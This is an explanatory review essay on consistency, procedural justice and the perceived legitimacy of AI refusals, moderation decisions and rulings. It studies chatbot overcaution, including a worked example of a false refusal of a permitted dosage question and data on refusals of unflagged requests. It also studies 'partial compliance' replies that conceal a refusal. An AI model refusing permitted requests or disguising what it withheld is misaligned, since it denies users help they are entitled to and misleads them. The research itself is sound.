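# Consistency across similar cases and the perceived legitimacy of AI refusals and rulings

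## What makes a decision seem fair, and when are two cases alike?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many small decisions about what people may have, say or claim. Chatbots decline requests, social media platforms use software to remove posts, and some dispute services use language models (programs that produce text) to draft rulings. These systems sometimes decide similar cases differently. Two older bodies of work bear on whether people will accept such decisions. Philosophers and lawyers have long asked when two cases are alike, and psychologists have studied procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority decides rather than of the outcome. Nearly all of the psychological evidence concerns human authorities such as judges, managers and police officers.

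Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. Omar asks the same chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day before it becomes dangerous. Both have a headache and want the figure on the packet. The chatbot gives Ruth the figure but tells Omar it cannot help. When an AI system declines all or part of a request, as it did with Omar's, that is a refusal. It is a false refusal if the system's own rules allow the request.

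Omar might complain that the chatbot is too strict, meaning that it refuses medical questions too often. Strictness is the share of cases in a given set that a decision-maker refuses, removes or decides against the person. He might instead complain that the refusal was a mistake. That complaint is about accuracy, which is whether the rules, properly applied, support the decision. If he sees Ruth's answer, he can complain about consistency, which means giving like cases the same decision across people, wordings, occasions and time.

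A chatbot can easily have some of these properties without the others. If ten people all send Omar's question and the rules allow an answer, a chatbot that refuses all ten is perfectly consistent and as strict as it could be, but wrong every time. A chatbot that refuses five of them at random is less strict and more accurate, but inconsistent.

Trust and perceived legitimacy are attitudes of the people who receive decisions. Trust is the expectation that a decision-maker is competent and well-meaning enough to rely on. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and that they ought to accept its decisions. Omar might still trust the chatbot's medical facts but think that a software company has no right to decide what he may know about a headache pill.

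### Treating like cases alike

The demand that equals be treated equally goes back at least to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argued that a distribution between two people is just when their shares stand in the same ratio as their merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) expresses this as X/Y = X′/Y′, where X and Y are the amounts of the relevant quality each person has, and X′ and Y′ are the shares they receive. People of equal merit therefore get equal shares. Aristotle wrote that quarrels start when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. He also saw that the formula cannot end those quarrels, because people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identified it with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence.

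The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided the idea of justice into a constant precept, "treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for which resemblances matter. Without the criterion, the precept is "an empty form", since any two people resemble each other in some ways and differ in others. A law against homicide should treat red-haired murderers like other murderers, but it would be unjust if it did not distinguish the sane from the insane.

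Hart also separated criticism of how an official applies a rule from criticism of the rule itself. When an official applies a rule, the rule determines which features count, and the official acts justly by applying it to everyone "without prejudice, interest, or caprice". People who criticise the rule need a standard from outside it, and those with different moral outlooks may never agree on one. So officials can justly administer an unjust law. In Hart's view, a legal system that denied everyone compensation for a serious injury would be unjust even though it treated everyone alike.

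Two cases are alike when they do not differ in any way that matters under the applicable rule or purpose. Whether Ruth's and Omar's cases are alike depends on the chatbot's rule. If the rule is to withhold doses from anyone who shows signs of wanting to harm themselves, Omar's words "before it becomes dangerous" might count as a weak sign, and the cases would then differ. If the rule is that figures printed on a medicine packet are always allowed, his wording is irrelevant and the cases are alike. Omar may think the first rule is bad because it treats his phrasing as a sign of danger, and he may be right, but applying that rule more consistently would not help him.

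Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, drew a more radical conclusion from the same observation. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in some respect, it would require the same treatment for everybody. "Alike" must therefore mean alike according to some moral or legal standard. But such a standard already prescribes how to treat each person, so once an official has followed it in each case, the idea of equality adds nothing. On this view, Omar should get his answer because the rule allows his question, and what Ruth got is irrelevant. Westen also thought that the language of equality causes confusion, and he wanted lawyers and moralists to give it up.

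Burton (1982) replied the same year in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, arguing that rules are empty in the same way that Westen found equality empty. The United States Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether hanging the state governor in effigy is speech. Hanging the governor in person also expresses a political opinion. A court distinguishes the two by comparing each with other acts, such as making a speech against the governor or hanging one's spouse, and deciding which resemblance is important. Applying the rule therefore depends on judgments of likeness, so an argument that rejects equality as empty would have to reject rules as well. Instructions for a chatbot raise the same difficulty, since a rule against assisting self-harm does not list the questions about paracetamol that it covers.

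Even if Westen's logic is sound, the principle still rules out decisions that depend on chance or irrelevant features. Whatever the relevant differences between medical questions are, a coin flip is not one of them, and under almost any defensible rule neither is a spelling mistake. A critic can object to such decisions without first settling what the right rule is. Westen could correctly answer that the rule itself condemns each of these decisions individually, but comparing them still provides evidence. When the rule dictates a single answer, an outsider who sees two different decisions in like cases knows that at least one is mistaken, even without being able to tell which.

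Some rules allow more than one correct answer. In *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, Marmor (2004) imagined an armed robber who receives ten years in prison for a crime that would justify any sentence between eight and twelve years. A second robber, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, then receives twelve. Neither sentence is wrong, but the second robber will want to know why he got two more years. Marmor found some value in uniformity here, because people who see that they are treated the same as others have less reason to suspect bias. He considered this value weak, however, and suggested that published reasons and a right of appeal might dispel the suspicion better. Chatbots have similar latitude, for example in how much detail to give about a dangerous combination of drugs.

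*Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?* (Johnson and Jordan, 2025) makes it harder to argue that the principle of deciding like cases alike is empty. Johnson and Jordan formalize the principle and derive two substantive requirements from it, Aristotle's rule of proportion and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which is roughly the demand that a community's law express one coherent set of principles. They also find that the principle decides far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most philosophers would reject. This is a reason to use it modestly, as a test for arbitrary decisions, and to argue separately about which differences between cases are relevant.

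Peters (1996), in *Foolish Consistency*, argued that consistency between court decisions has no value apart from its results. Marmor's point about suspicion is also about results, since it depends on what the parties come to believe about the judge. Whether people form such beliefs is a question for psychology.

### Procedural justice

The psychological research began in the 1970s with John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a lawyer, who compared ways of settling disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over which facts and arguments reach the person who decides. In an adversarial trial, a judge makes the decision, but the parties keep much of the control over the process because their lawyers choose and present the evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, the judge also runs the inquiry. Participants in their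 experiments tended to rate the adversarial procedure as fairer, even when they lost. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) traces an enormous literature on how much citizens care about process back to this early work.

Later researchers mostly use the term "voice" for the chance to state one's view or facts before a decision. Thibaut and Walker thought people want control over the process because it helps them get a fair outcome. Van Prooijen, Ståhl and colleagues (2012), in *Injustice for All or Just for Me?*, accept that voice raises people's hopes for the outcome, but give more weight to what people learn about their standing when an authority listens to them, which is that it sees them as worthwhile members of the community.

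Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, offered a broader account in 1980. He proposed that people judge a procedure by six rules:

- **Consistency:** the authority uses the same procedure for everyone and keeps it reasonably stable over time.
- **Bias suppression:** the authority keeps self-interest and preconceptions out of the decision.
- **Accuracy:** the authority relies on good information.
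- **Correctability:** there is some way to review and reverse a bad decision.
- **Representativeness:** the procedure reflects the concerns and values of the people it affects. Van Prooijen and colleagues place voice closest to this rule.
- **Ethicality:** the procedure respects basic moral standards, for instance by avoiding deception.

The consistency rule requires a decision-maker to treat people alike and to stay consistent over time, and these demands can conflict. A chatbot that refuses a question to everybody in March and, after an update, answers it for everybody in April treats people alike but is inconsistent over time. One that gives fuller answers to people who write fluent English is inconsistent between persons, even if it does so for years. Inconsistency over time is often easier to defend, because the April users have gained from the change and an authority that never changed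 could never correct a mistake.

Leventhal's rule is also about procedures, and the same procedure does not guarantee the same decision. Language models commonly generate text partly at random, so one model can put Ruth and Omar, or Ruth twice, through an identical process and produce different decisions, much as a lottery treats all ticket-holders the same way and pays only some of them. Findings about officials who give one person a hearing and deny it to another therefore apply only partly to such a system. None of the six rules concerns strictness, so a harsh authority can satisfy them all.

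The best-known modern account comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, name four things that people look for in an authority: voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and trustworthy motives. Neutrality means deciding by rules and facts, without favouring any person or group. Consistency is not listed separately but fits most naturally under neutrality. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement* (2025), which adapts the scheme for people who police protected areas, accordingly recommends "unbiased, consistent decisions based on transparent reasoning".

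Organisational psychologists treat explanation as part of informational justice, which they distinguish from the fairness of the procedure, the outcome and personal treatment. Informational justice depends on whether the authority is candid, gives its reasons promptly and fits them to the person's case. Omar's refusal came without a reason, so it would rate poorly by this standard whatever Ruth had received. With an honest reason, he would also have known which feature of his question counted against him, which would have helped him judge whether his case was like Ruth's.

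Van Prooijen and colleagues point out that most experiments in this research measured how people react to their own treatment without giving them information about anyone else's. This is a major gap for the study of consistency, because nobody can detect inconsistency from a single decision. Only a few experiments have let participants compare their treatment with someone else's.

### From fair treatment to compliance

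Tyler and colleagues argue that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, and that people who see it as legitimate obey the law and cooperate with officials, even when nobody is watching. They accept that fear of punishment also makes people obey, but say its measured effects are usually small and that perceived legitimacy predicts behaviour at least as well. *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, adds that people's views of a decision depend more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on whether they got the decision they wanted. If fair treatment had the same effect with chatbots, a user who thought a refusal was fair would be more likely to accept it and less likely to reword the request until it got through.

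Much of the evidence that fair treatment builds legitimacy, and that legitimacy in turn increases compliance, is correlational. In surveys, people who describe the police as fair also tend to regard them as legitimate and report obeying the law, but someone who already respects the police may simply remember a traffic stop more favorably. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, updated their 2017 critique and still found no good evidence that policies which make officers fairer change people's views of legitimacy and thereby their compliance. They also argued that a few polite encounters will not much change views of the police formed over a lifetime by family, community and history, and that people can know robbery is wrong without respecting the police. They nonetheless hold that fair treatment has value in its own right. Thacher, in *The limits of procedural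 justice*, likewise accepts the association but finds little support for the claim that deliberate efforts at fairness will substantially improve public cooperation.

Tyler (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Policing*, conceded that little research within policing had tested the whole chain, but argued that large literatures in social psychology and management make a plausible case for it. Experiments have since strengthened the early links. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’* (2025), about 300 people judged how police treated somebody else. Those who saw fair treatment rated the police 3.70 on average for trust and 3.28 for legitimacy, against 3.01 and 2.80 among those who saw unfair treatment. Posch also found that procedural justice affects police legitimacy, in a thesis that drew on a Scottish field trial and several randomised experiments.

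*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include one of the 2017 critics, reports a randomised trial in crime hot spots in several cities. Intensive training made officers behave more fairly. Arrests and crime fell, and residents' perceptions of police harassment and violence improved. This is good evidence that fair treatment can have practical effects, but weaker evidence that it does so by increasing legitimacy. A view about harassment is not a belief that the police are entitled to decide, and crime may have fallen for another reason.

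Which factors matter most may also vary between countries. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors* (2026), a study from Guangzhou, describes a strong consensus that procedural justice is the main source of police legitimacy. But it cites earlier Chinese research in which the lawfulness of the police mattered most, and fair distribution of police services mattered more than procedural justice.

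Nagin and Telep's point about a lifetime of influences may apply less to chatbots, which most people have known about for only a few years. If so, a single refusal could affect how legitimate people think a chatbot is more than a single traffic stop affects how legitimate they think the police are. This is a conjecture that research on the police cannot settle.

### Refusals, moderation decisions and rulings

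AI decisions also differ in ways that affect what a fair procedure would require. A refusal usually involves one person and the system, although the rule behind it may protect someone outside the conversation. The stakes are often low, as they are for Omar, who can read the packet, but they are higher when someone needs medical information quickly and has no other source. Chatbots seldom offer a formal appeal, so users reword the question, ask again or try a competitor, and may discover how consistent the system is.

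A moderation decision affects a post's author, its readers and often someone the post attacks. The author can lose an audience or income if the post is removed, while leaving it up can harm its target. Large platforms generally let authors appeal, and European Union law requires them to give reasons and handle complaints.

An arbitral ruling settles a dispute between two parties, so whatever the arbitrator denies to one side benefits the other. An arbitrator can therefore be called strict only from one side's point of view, for example based on the share of consumers' claims against companies that the arbitrator rejects. Large sums of money can be at stake. The loser usually has little chance of appealing a binding award, because courts in most countries will set one aside only on narrow grounds, such as a party not having had a proper opportunity to present its case.

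## Do people object more to unequal treatment than to strict treatment?

Suppose one chatbot refuses every question about medicine doses, and another refuses half of them with no pattern users can find. Researchers could give each chatbot to a separate group, show everyone how it answered the other users, and ask how much they trust it. The second chatbot is less strict, so if people trusted it less, its inconsistency would be the likely reason. Researchers have rarely made this kind of direct comparison. Most of the experiments that come close study human authorities, and many of them vary whether people get a say while keeping the decision itself the same. Denying people a say is a rough stand-in for strictness because it is unwelcome and can be imposed on everyone or only on some, although it differs from refusing what they asked for.

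The closest evidence comes from research on managers. In *Is Consistently Unfair Better Than Sporadically Fair?*, Matta, Scott and colleagues (2017) studied how employees react when a boss's fairness varies from day to day. In a laboratory study, participants wore heart monitors while they did computer tasks and received regular feedback that was always fair, always unfair, or a mixture of the two. According to Terry College of Business' *Good, bad or inconsistent*, those who received mixed feedback had higher heart rates throughout, which suggests that they felt more stress. In a field study of workers and supervisors from 95 employers, employees with erratic bosses were more stressed and less satisfied with their jobs than those whose bosses were consistently unfair.

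People in the mixed group received less unfair feedback than people who received only unfair feedback, so the amount of bad treatment cannot explain the result. In a later paper, Matta, Scott and colleagues (2020) describe day-to-day variability in fairness as at least as important as its average level. However, stress does not necessarily imply distrust. An employee may dread tomorrow's feedback because it is unpredictable, without concluding that the boss has no right to give it. The feedback also varied over time for the same person, so participants did not have to see a colleague treated better.

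Unlike these employees, chatbot users can ask again. If a chatbot refuses half the time at random, a user who asks three times has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one answer. Some users may therefore prefer an erratic chatbot to a strict one, whatever they think of its fairness.

### Keeping to what people expect

Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke (1996), in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect*, tested the part of Leventhal's consistency rule that concerns stability over time. They compared people who expected to have a say in a decision with people who expected none. According to Summereder, Streicher and Batinic (2014), in *Voice or Consistency?*, having a say made the decision seem fairer only to those who had expected it. Among people who had expected no say, getting one either made no difference or made the decision seem less fair than being denied one.

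Surprisingly, people can rate an authority lower for listening to them. Leventhal's explanation was that a sudden change violates the standard the authority has set, even if the change is welcome. People may also wonder why the authority changed its mind.

These results concern whether an authority meets people's expectations, not whether it treats people equally. An authority can meet each person's expectations and still treat people unequally if it has led them to expect different things. Still, the finding suggests that a chatbot company could try telling users about its rules in advance. If the company states at the start that its chatbot never gives dosage information, Omar may find the refusal fairer than if the opening screen had invited questions about medicines. His rating would then reflect how well the company had prepared him, and the same preparation would raise ratings of a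 poor rule as much as those of a good one.

### Treating one person worse than another

*How do people react to negative procedures?* (Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues, 2006) examines unequal treatment of people. In Experiment 1, some participants learned that the experimenter had denied them a say but given one to another participant. They reacted worst when both the experimenter and the other participant belonged to a different group from their own, which gave them grounds to suspect favouritism.

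In-Mind's *Fairness Judgments*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes a study (Experiment 2) in which an experimenter was to divide lottery tickets between two people. The experimenter seemed to like both, dislike both, prefer the participant, or prefer the other person. When the experimenter refused to hear participants' views, they rated the procedure least fair if the experimenter seemed to prefer the other person. They rated it no less fair when the experimenter seemed to dislike both people than when the experimenter seemed to like both. This is fairly direct evidence that people mind unequal treatment more than hostility directed equally at everyone, at least from a person whose attitudes they can see.

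This study is weaker evidence that people care about equality itself. Participants whom the experimenter preferred responded to the procedure just as participants with an impartial experimenter did, so the bias troubled people only when it worked against them. Even then, signs of bias affected people's reactions only when the experimenter denied them a chance to give their views. Van Prooijen and colleagues conclude that people use what they know of an authority's attitudes to make sense of bad treatment.

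On that account, Omar's reaction to seeing Ruth's answer should depend on what he thinks caused the difference. He may only be annoyed if he puts it down to chance, but if he suspects that the chatbot treats people with English names better, he would see the difference as evidence of prejudice. The experiments cannot show how readily people infer prejudice in software, which has no visible likes and dislikes.

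*The social construction of injustice* (Lind, Kray and Thompson, 1998) reports an older experiment that counts more strongly against the idea that people object to inequality as such. Each group of three people had three occasions on which members might have a say. In some groups, the decision-maker denied each member a say once. In others, the decision-maker denied one member a say all three times and never denied the other two. Both arrangements had three denials in nine opportunities, so they were equally strict and differed only in how the denials were distributed.

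The two privileged members, who had watched someone else lose out every time, rated the decision-maker as fairer than did people who had each lost out once. Lind and colleagues conclude that a mild injustice to oneself shapes a group's impression of an authority more than reports of a severe injustice to somebody else. After discussion, the groups' ratings of unfairness were more extreme than the average of their members' individual ratings. Under some conditions, however, people give the treatment of others about as much weight as their own.

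A chatbot's average trust score across users can be high even when it treats some users very differently from others. If it refuses only a small group, most users never experience a refusal, and the average may be higher than if every user got an occasional one.

### When the answer is no

An official can apply a rule consistently and still disappoint the person affected. Kaufmann, Ingrams and Jacobs (2021) examined this case in *Being consistent matters*, using a survey experiment that asked United States citizens to consider a summons for federal jury duty. The experiment separately varied whether officials applied the rules consistently and whether the decision favoured the respondent. Respondents then rated the procedure's red tape, meaning how far the rules seemed a pointless burden.

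Consistent application and a favourable outcome each reduced perceived red tape, but consistency reduced it less for people whom the officials turned down than for people who got what they wanted. If the same holds for chatbots, telling Omar that everybody gets the same refusal won't fully make up for his disappointment, and the users a company most needs to persuade will be the hardest to persuade this way.

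Kaufmann and colleagues had expected some interaction but saw reasons for it to run in either direction. Citizens might feel that they deserve a good outcome when officials have followed the rules, and attribute the decision to official whim when the rules have not been followed. That reasoning fits the study's results. But Kaufmann and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which procedural fairness mattered most to people who had received bad news, which would suggest that people who are refused should care most about consistency.

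Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos offer a way to reconcile the two patterns. In three studies, they found that which pattern appeared depended on whether people already trusted the authority. An unfair procedure did the most harm when trust was high and the outcome was bad, while a fair procedure did the most good when trust was low and the outcome was good. They attribute this to people reacting most strongly to treatment they didn't expect. Someone who distrusts an authority expects to lose and to be treated unfairly, so a refusal tends to confirm their low opinion even if the process was sound.

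The jury experiment may therefore reflect how Americans feel about federal procedures, though that is a guess. The same refusal could also affect two chatbot users differently. A user who trusts the system would be shocked to learn that it had answered the same request from someone else. Proof of consistency would do little to reassure a user who already thinks the system is arbitrary.

Reputation had a similar effect in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, which reports two experiments on authorities from outside the participant's own group. A fair procedure made people more willing to accept a decision, and less inclined to protest, only when the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. When it had a reputation for bias, procedural fairness made no difference, and there was some evidence that people judged the decision by whether it favoured them. Becoming consistent may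 therefore do little to increase acceptance of an authority's decisions once people consider it biased.

In *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018) studied the people who apply rules rather than those subject to them. They combined two experiments using invented workplace cases with a survey of employees in two local governments. In one case, participants imagined being supervisors whose organisation required them to suspend an employee for a week for too many unexcused absences, and chose whether to follow the rule or break it.

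Putting a rule in writing and applying it consistently each made people more likely to follow it. Borry and colleagues suggest that officials look to their peers to judge how much bending is acceptable. If most supervisors let absences pass, the next one will probably do the same. Following the rule here meant suspending someone, so greater consistency could also mean greater strictness. That makes the two hard to separate in real organisations, where an inconsistent office is often also a lenient one. The study did not examine whether the suspended employee would prefer consistency or leniency.

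### When other people's outcomes are hidden

Most people who receive a decision do not know what others in their position got. *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) uses this to explain the fair process effect, the common finding that people think better of an outcome when they think the procedure was fair. It proposes that people would ideally judge whether an outcome is fair by comparing it with the outcomes of others, and that they use the fairness of the procedure as a substitute when they cannot. A follow-up, *Evaluating Outcomes by Means of the Fair Process Effect* (van den Bos, Wilke and colleagues, 1998), supports this explanation, since the procedure carried less weight when people knew what another person had received.

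Before Omar sees Ruth's answer, he can judge the chatbot only by how it treated him, such as whether it asked why he wanted the figure and whether it gave a reason for refusing. A polite, well-explained refusal may satisfy him even if the system has just answered the same question for a thousand other people. Once Ruth shows him her screen, he can compare the two responses, and courtesy should matter less to him.

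Experiments that show each participant a single decision therefore probably make voice and explanation look more important than they would be to people who can compare decisions. Experiments that show participants someone else being treated better have the opposite bias. Private conversations with a chatbot resemble the single-decision experiments until users share screenshots with each other or ask the question again.

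### Voice and consistency across cultures

Research on voice comes largely from Western countries, where people tend to expect authorities to consult them. Summereder and colleagues asked whether voice and consistency matter equally to people who differ in power distance, which is how far less powerful people accept that power is unequal. They expected consistency to matter most to people high in power distance, who are said to want structure from a superior more than consultation.

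Their first study used 258 students from ten countries. They classed Austria, Germany and Australia as low in power distance and seven Asian countries as high. Each student read about a new manager reallocating offices after a merger. In one pair of stories, the manager either consulted the staff or ignored them. In the other pair, the manager either followed predetermined criteria the staff could trace, or decided spontaneously on grounds nobody could work out. The students then rated how much they would trust the manager and whether they would think of quitting.

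Voice had a large effect on trust among the students from low power-distance countries, with a regression coefficient of 0.89. Among the others, the coefficient was 0.17 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Consistency raised trust in both groups, with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.57, contrary to the expectation that it would matter more to people high in power distance. Thoughts of quitting followed the same pattern.

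This is some reason to think that consistency would help a chatbot with users around the world, while a chance to argue one's case would mainly please some of them. But the stories did not isolate consistency. None described two employees with equal claims who got different offices. The consistent manager was also predictable and transparent, while the inconsistent one left people surprised and uninformed, so students may have trusted the consistent manager more because they understood the decision.

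The second study came closer to the treatment of like cases. In it, 161 Austrian employees rated the fairness of two scenarios from 1 to 7. In one, a supervisor publicly graded presentations and gave poor marks to some good ones and high marks to some obviously bad ones, with no detectable pattern. In the other, a supervisor decided alone how to cut costs, which would affect everyone's working conditions. The employees rated both low, giving the arbitrary grading an average of 2.74 and the decision without consultation 2.53.

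Employees low in power distance rated the lack of voice as clearly worse than arbitrary treatment (2.28 against 2.61), while those high in power distance showed no significant difference. So arbitrary treatment was not rated worse overall, even though the scenario described it vividly. The comparison is rough because the scenarios also differed in stakes, and a cut to one's working conditions may be more serious than a bad mark for a presentation.

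Summereder and colleagues suggest that consistency is like a basic condition of employment, in that people resent its absence but feel little gratitude when it is present, whereas a chance to be heard can win goodwill. Their studies did not test this directly. If they are right, users would seldom praise a chatbot for treating similar cases the same way, and a company that set its priorities based on praise would undervalue consistency.

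### Equally good models that disagree

Software can make arbitrary decisions without favouritism or mood. Developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people, so that one model would grant a loan that another would refuse. Computer scientists call this multiplicity. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for a dataset used to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend. Depending on the type of model, between 44% and 69% of the predictions could change with the choice among roughly equally good models.

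Meyer and colleagues asked 358 adults in the United States to rate the fairness of an AI system before and after learning that a second, equally good model disagreed with it about some people. Each respondent considered one of eight uses of AI, which included detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax, upgrading airline passengers and removing fake reviews.

The overall ratings did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, respondents' confidence that the system's decisions would be good and fair fell by 0.12 points, and their willingness to call its use appropriate rose by 0.13 points. Philosophers and computer scientists had mostly worried about the fairness of using such a model at all, so the second change went against their expectation.

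The study's design limits what the null result can show. Respondents had to read an explanation of multiplicity and pass a test on it before they gave their first rating. Some may already have taken it into account in that rating, which would leave little room for later ratings to fall. Meyer and colleagues also acknowledge that the concept is hard to grasp. A respondent can pick the right definition from a list without understanding what multiplicity means for a person whom one model accepts and the other rejects.

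Respondents had much firmer views about what to do when the models disagree. The survey asked them to choose between pairs of methods, so a method they neither liked nor disliked would be chosen about 50% of the time. They chose letting a human expert decide in 79.5% of the pairs that included it, and picking the outcome at random in only 27.9%. They also disliked the standard practice of using one model and ignoring the other, though they usually preferred it to randomising.

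A single model treats identical cases identically, even if the choice of that model was arbitrary. Randomising removes that consistency. Meyer and colleagues point out that the two methods are mathematically much the same for one person facing one decision, since that person cannot know either outcome in advance. They suggest that people may be imagining repeated encounters with the system, or may see a fixed model as more predictable and easier to hold to account. Respondents placed some value on consistency but did not think it enough to make an arbitrary decision fair.

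Another option was to give the undesirable outcome to everyone about whom the models disagreed, for instance by refusing them all. This is harsher than a lottery, which would spare some of them, but it treats them alike, so comparing the two comes unusually close to setting strictness against inconsistency. People disliked both, and although randomising was the least popular of all the options, the difference between it and the harsh rule was not statistically significant. Which they disliked more may depend on the setting, because the harsh rule was more acceptable when the decision imposed a penalty or the stakes were low, and randomising was more acceptable when the decision gave people a benefit.

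The strong preference for a human expert is hard to interpret as a preference for consistency, since experts also disagree with one another. Respondents may have wanted someone who would listen to them or who could answer for the decision. No respondent learned that the models had disagreed about their own case. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower fairness ratings, as receiving an unwanted outcome does.

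## How do users react when an AI system refuses?

Experiments on chatbot refusals have mostly varied how often the system refuses or how it words the refusal. Unlike the research on managers and juries, they test AI systems directly, but they provide little evidence about consistency. Participants usually see one response to each question, so they cannot tell whether someone else got a different one.

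### Refusing more often

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of refusal frequency on 599 adults in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's response to each. The researchers generated the responses in advance and displayed them as if the system were typing. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Half of the remaining responses were correct, and half were plausible but false. Some groups saw refusals without a reason, while in others the system added that it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information.

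These were all refusals for lack of knowledge. The system never withheld something it could have provided, as the chatbot did with Omar.

On a five-point scale, average satisfaction with unexplained refusals was 1.23 among people who saw two of them and 1.24 among people who saw four. Giving a reason raised the average to 1.91 for people who saw two refusals but only to 1.41 for people who saw four, and the increase for four was not statistically significant. Perhaps giving a reason helps when refusals are occasional but not when they are frequent. But participants who saw four refusals also read each of the two stock reasons twice, so the reasons may have begun to look like boilerplate.

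Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A company that trained its chatbot only on user satisfaction could therefore teach it to guess. Participants also did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions.

At the end, participants rated the system on 13 items, including whether it was competent, reliable and trustworthy. These ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups, so people disliked the refusals without thinking less of the system. However, people with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than those that refused. Their ratings did not differ significantly between two refusals and four.

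This is some evidence that a moderate increase in strictness does little harm to trust. But the range was narrow, from 11% to 22% of responses, and participants had no personal need for the answers. None of the 13 items covered whether the system was entitled to refuse, so the study did not measure perceived legitimacy.

Nahar and colleagues varied how often the system refused, not how consistently it treated similar cases. But they rotated the refusals, so the system refused a given question for some participants and answered it for others. Participants could not see this inconsistency, so their ratings could not reflect it.

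### Refusing in different words

Wester and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of refusal styles in *As an AI language model, I cannot*. They compared brief denials that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials, in one study about technical limits and another about company policy. People found the brief denials more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate, and generally liked the diverting ones.

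Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Let Them Down Easy!*, where 480 participants evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Each participant sent eight neutrally worded requests while imagining an assigned purpose for each. For example, a participant asking which documents verify a person's identity might imagine being a notary preparing for a signing or a thief planning to impersonate someone. The chatbot answered four requests in full and handled each of the other four in a different restrictive style.

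The table shows how much each style changed average ratings, on seven-point scales, compared with a full answer.

| Style | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out specifics | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
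| Direct refusal | Declines briefly | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |

Partial compliance did much better than the other three styles, probably in part because it gave people something they could use. Many of the requests were broad, such as how vaccines work, so general information came close to a full answer. It would be less helpful for a request like Omar's, which was for one specific figure.

Another likely reason is that people did not always recognise partial compliance as a refusal. Zheng and colleagues designed these responses to be vague and never state a refusal, and they call the effect an "illusion of compliance". When participants rated how far the chatbot had done what they asked, partial compliance scored 1.34 points below a full answer, while direct refusal scored 4.18 points below. Participants also rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal,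 although the chatbot did not tell them it had withheld anything.

This makes the result awkward for procedural justice, under which an authority should be candid. If the chatbot had replied to Omar with a pleasant paragraph about reading medicine labels, he might not have realised that it had decided against him. If so, he could not have questioned the decision or compared it with Ruth's answer. A chatbot could instead give general help and say what it has left out, but the study did not test this.

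Frequent chatbot users may also learn to spot the concealment. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in mental health support by surveying 53 people and interviewing 16, a mix of users and mental health professionals. One user preferred blunt refusals because they were "easy to identify". She saw soft refusals that changed the subject as camouflaged, and they made it harder for her to work out what was going on.

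In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, how well a response matched participants' expectations predicted their satisfaction better than any other rating. The imagined purpose explained almost none of the remaining variation. This fits the earlier finding by van den Bos and colleagues that people judge a procedure against their expectations. But participants gave the two ratings together, and someone who likes a response may be more inclined to say it met expectations. Participants were also playing a role, and someone pretending to be a thief has little reason to resent a refusal.

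### Refusing on moral grounds

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send their own request to two language models and vote for the better response or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Technical refusals, in which the model said it lacked the ability or information, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals won 4%.

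Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when moderation software had flagged the request as harmful and 7% when it had not. They won between 15% and 17% of the time when the request involved hate or illegal activity. Seven in ten ethical refusals responded to requests that the software had not flagged, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals won more often, as did those that stayed closer to the subject of the request. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher.

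A vote for one response over another is a weak measure of trust. Someone who wants an answer will usually vote for the response that contains one, even if they accept that the other model was entitled to refuse. Voters who saw an answer beside a refusal also learned that another system had allowed the request. Omar was in a similar position when he looked at Ruth's screen, although in his case a single system made both decisions. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether people were annoyed at the difference or just wanted an answer.

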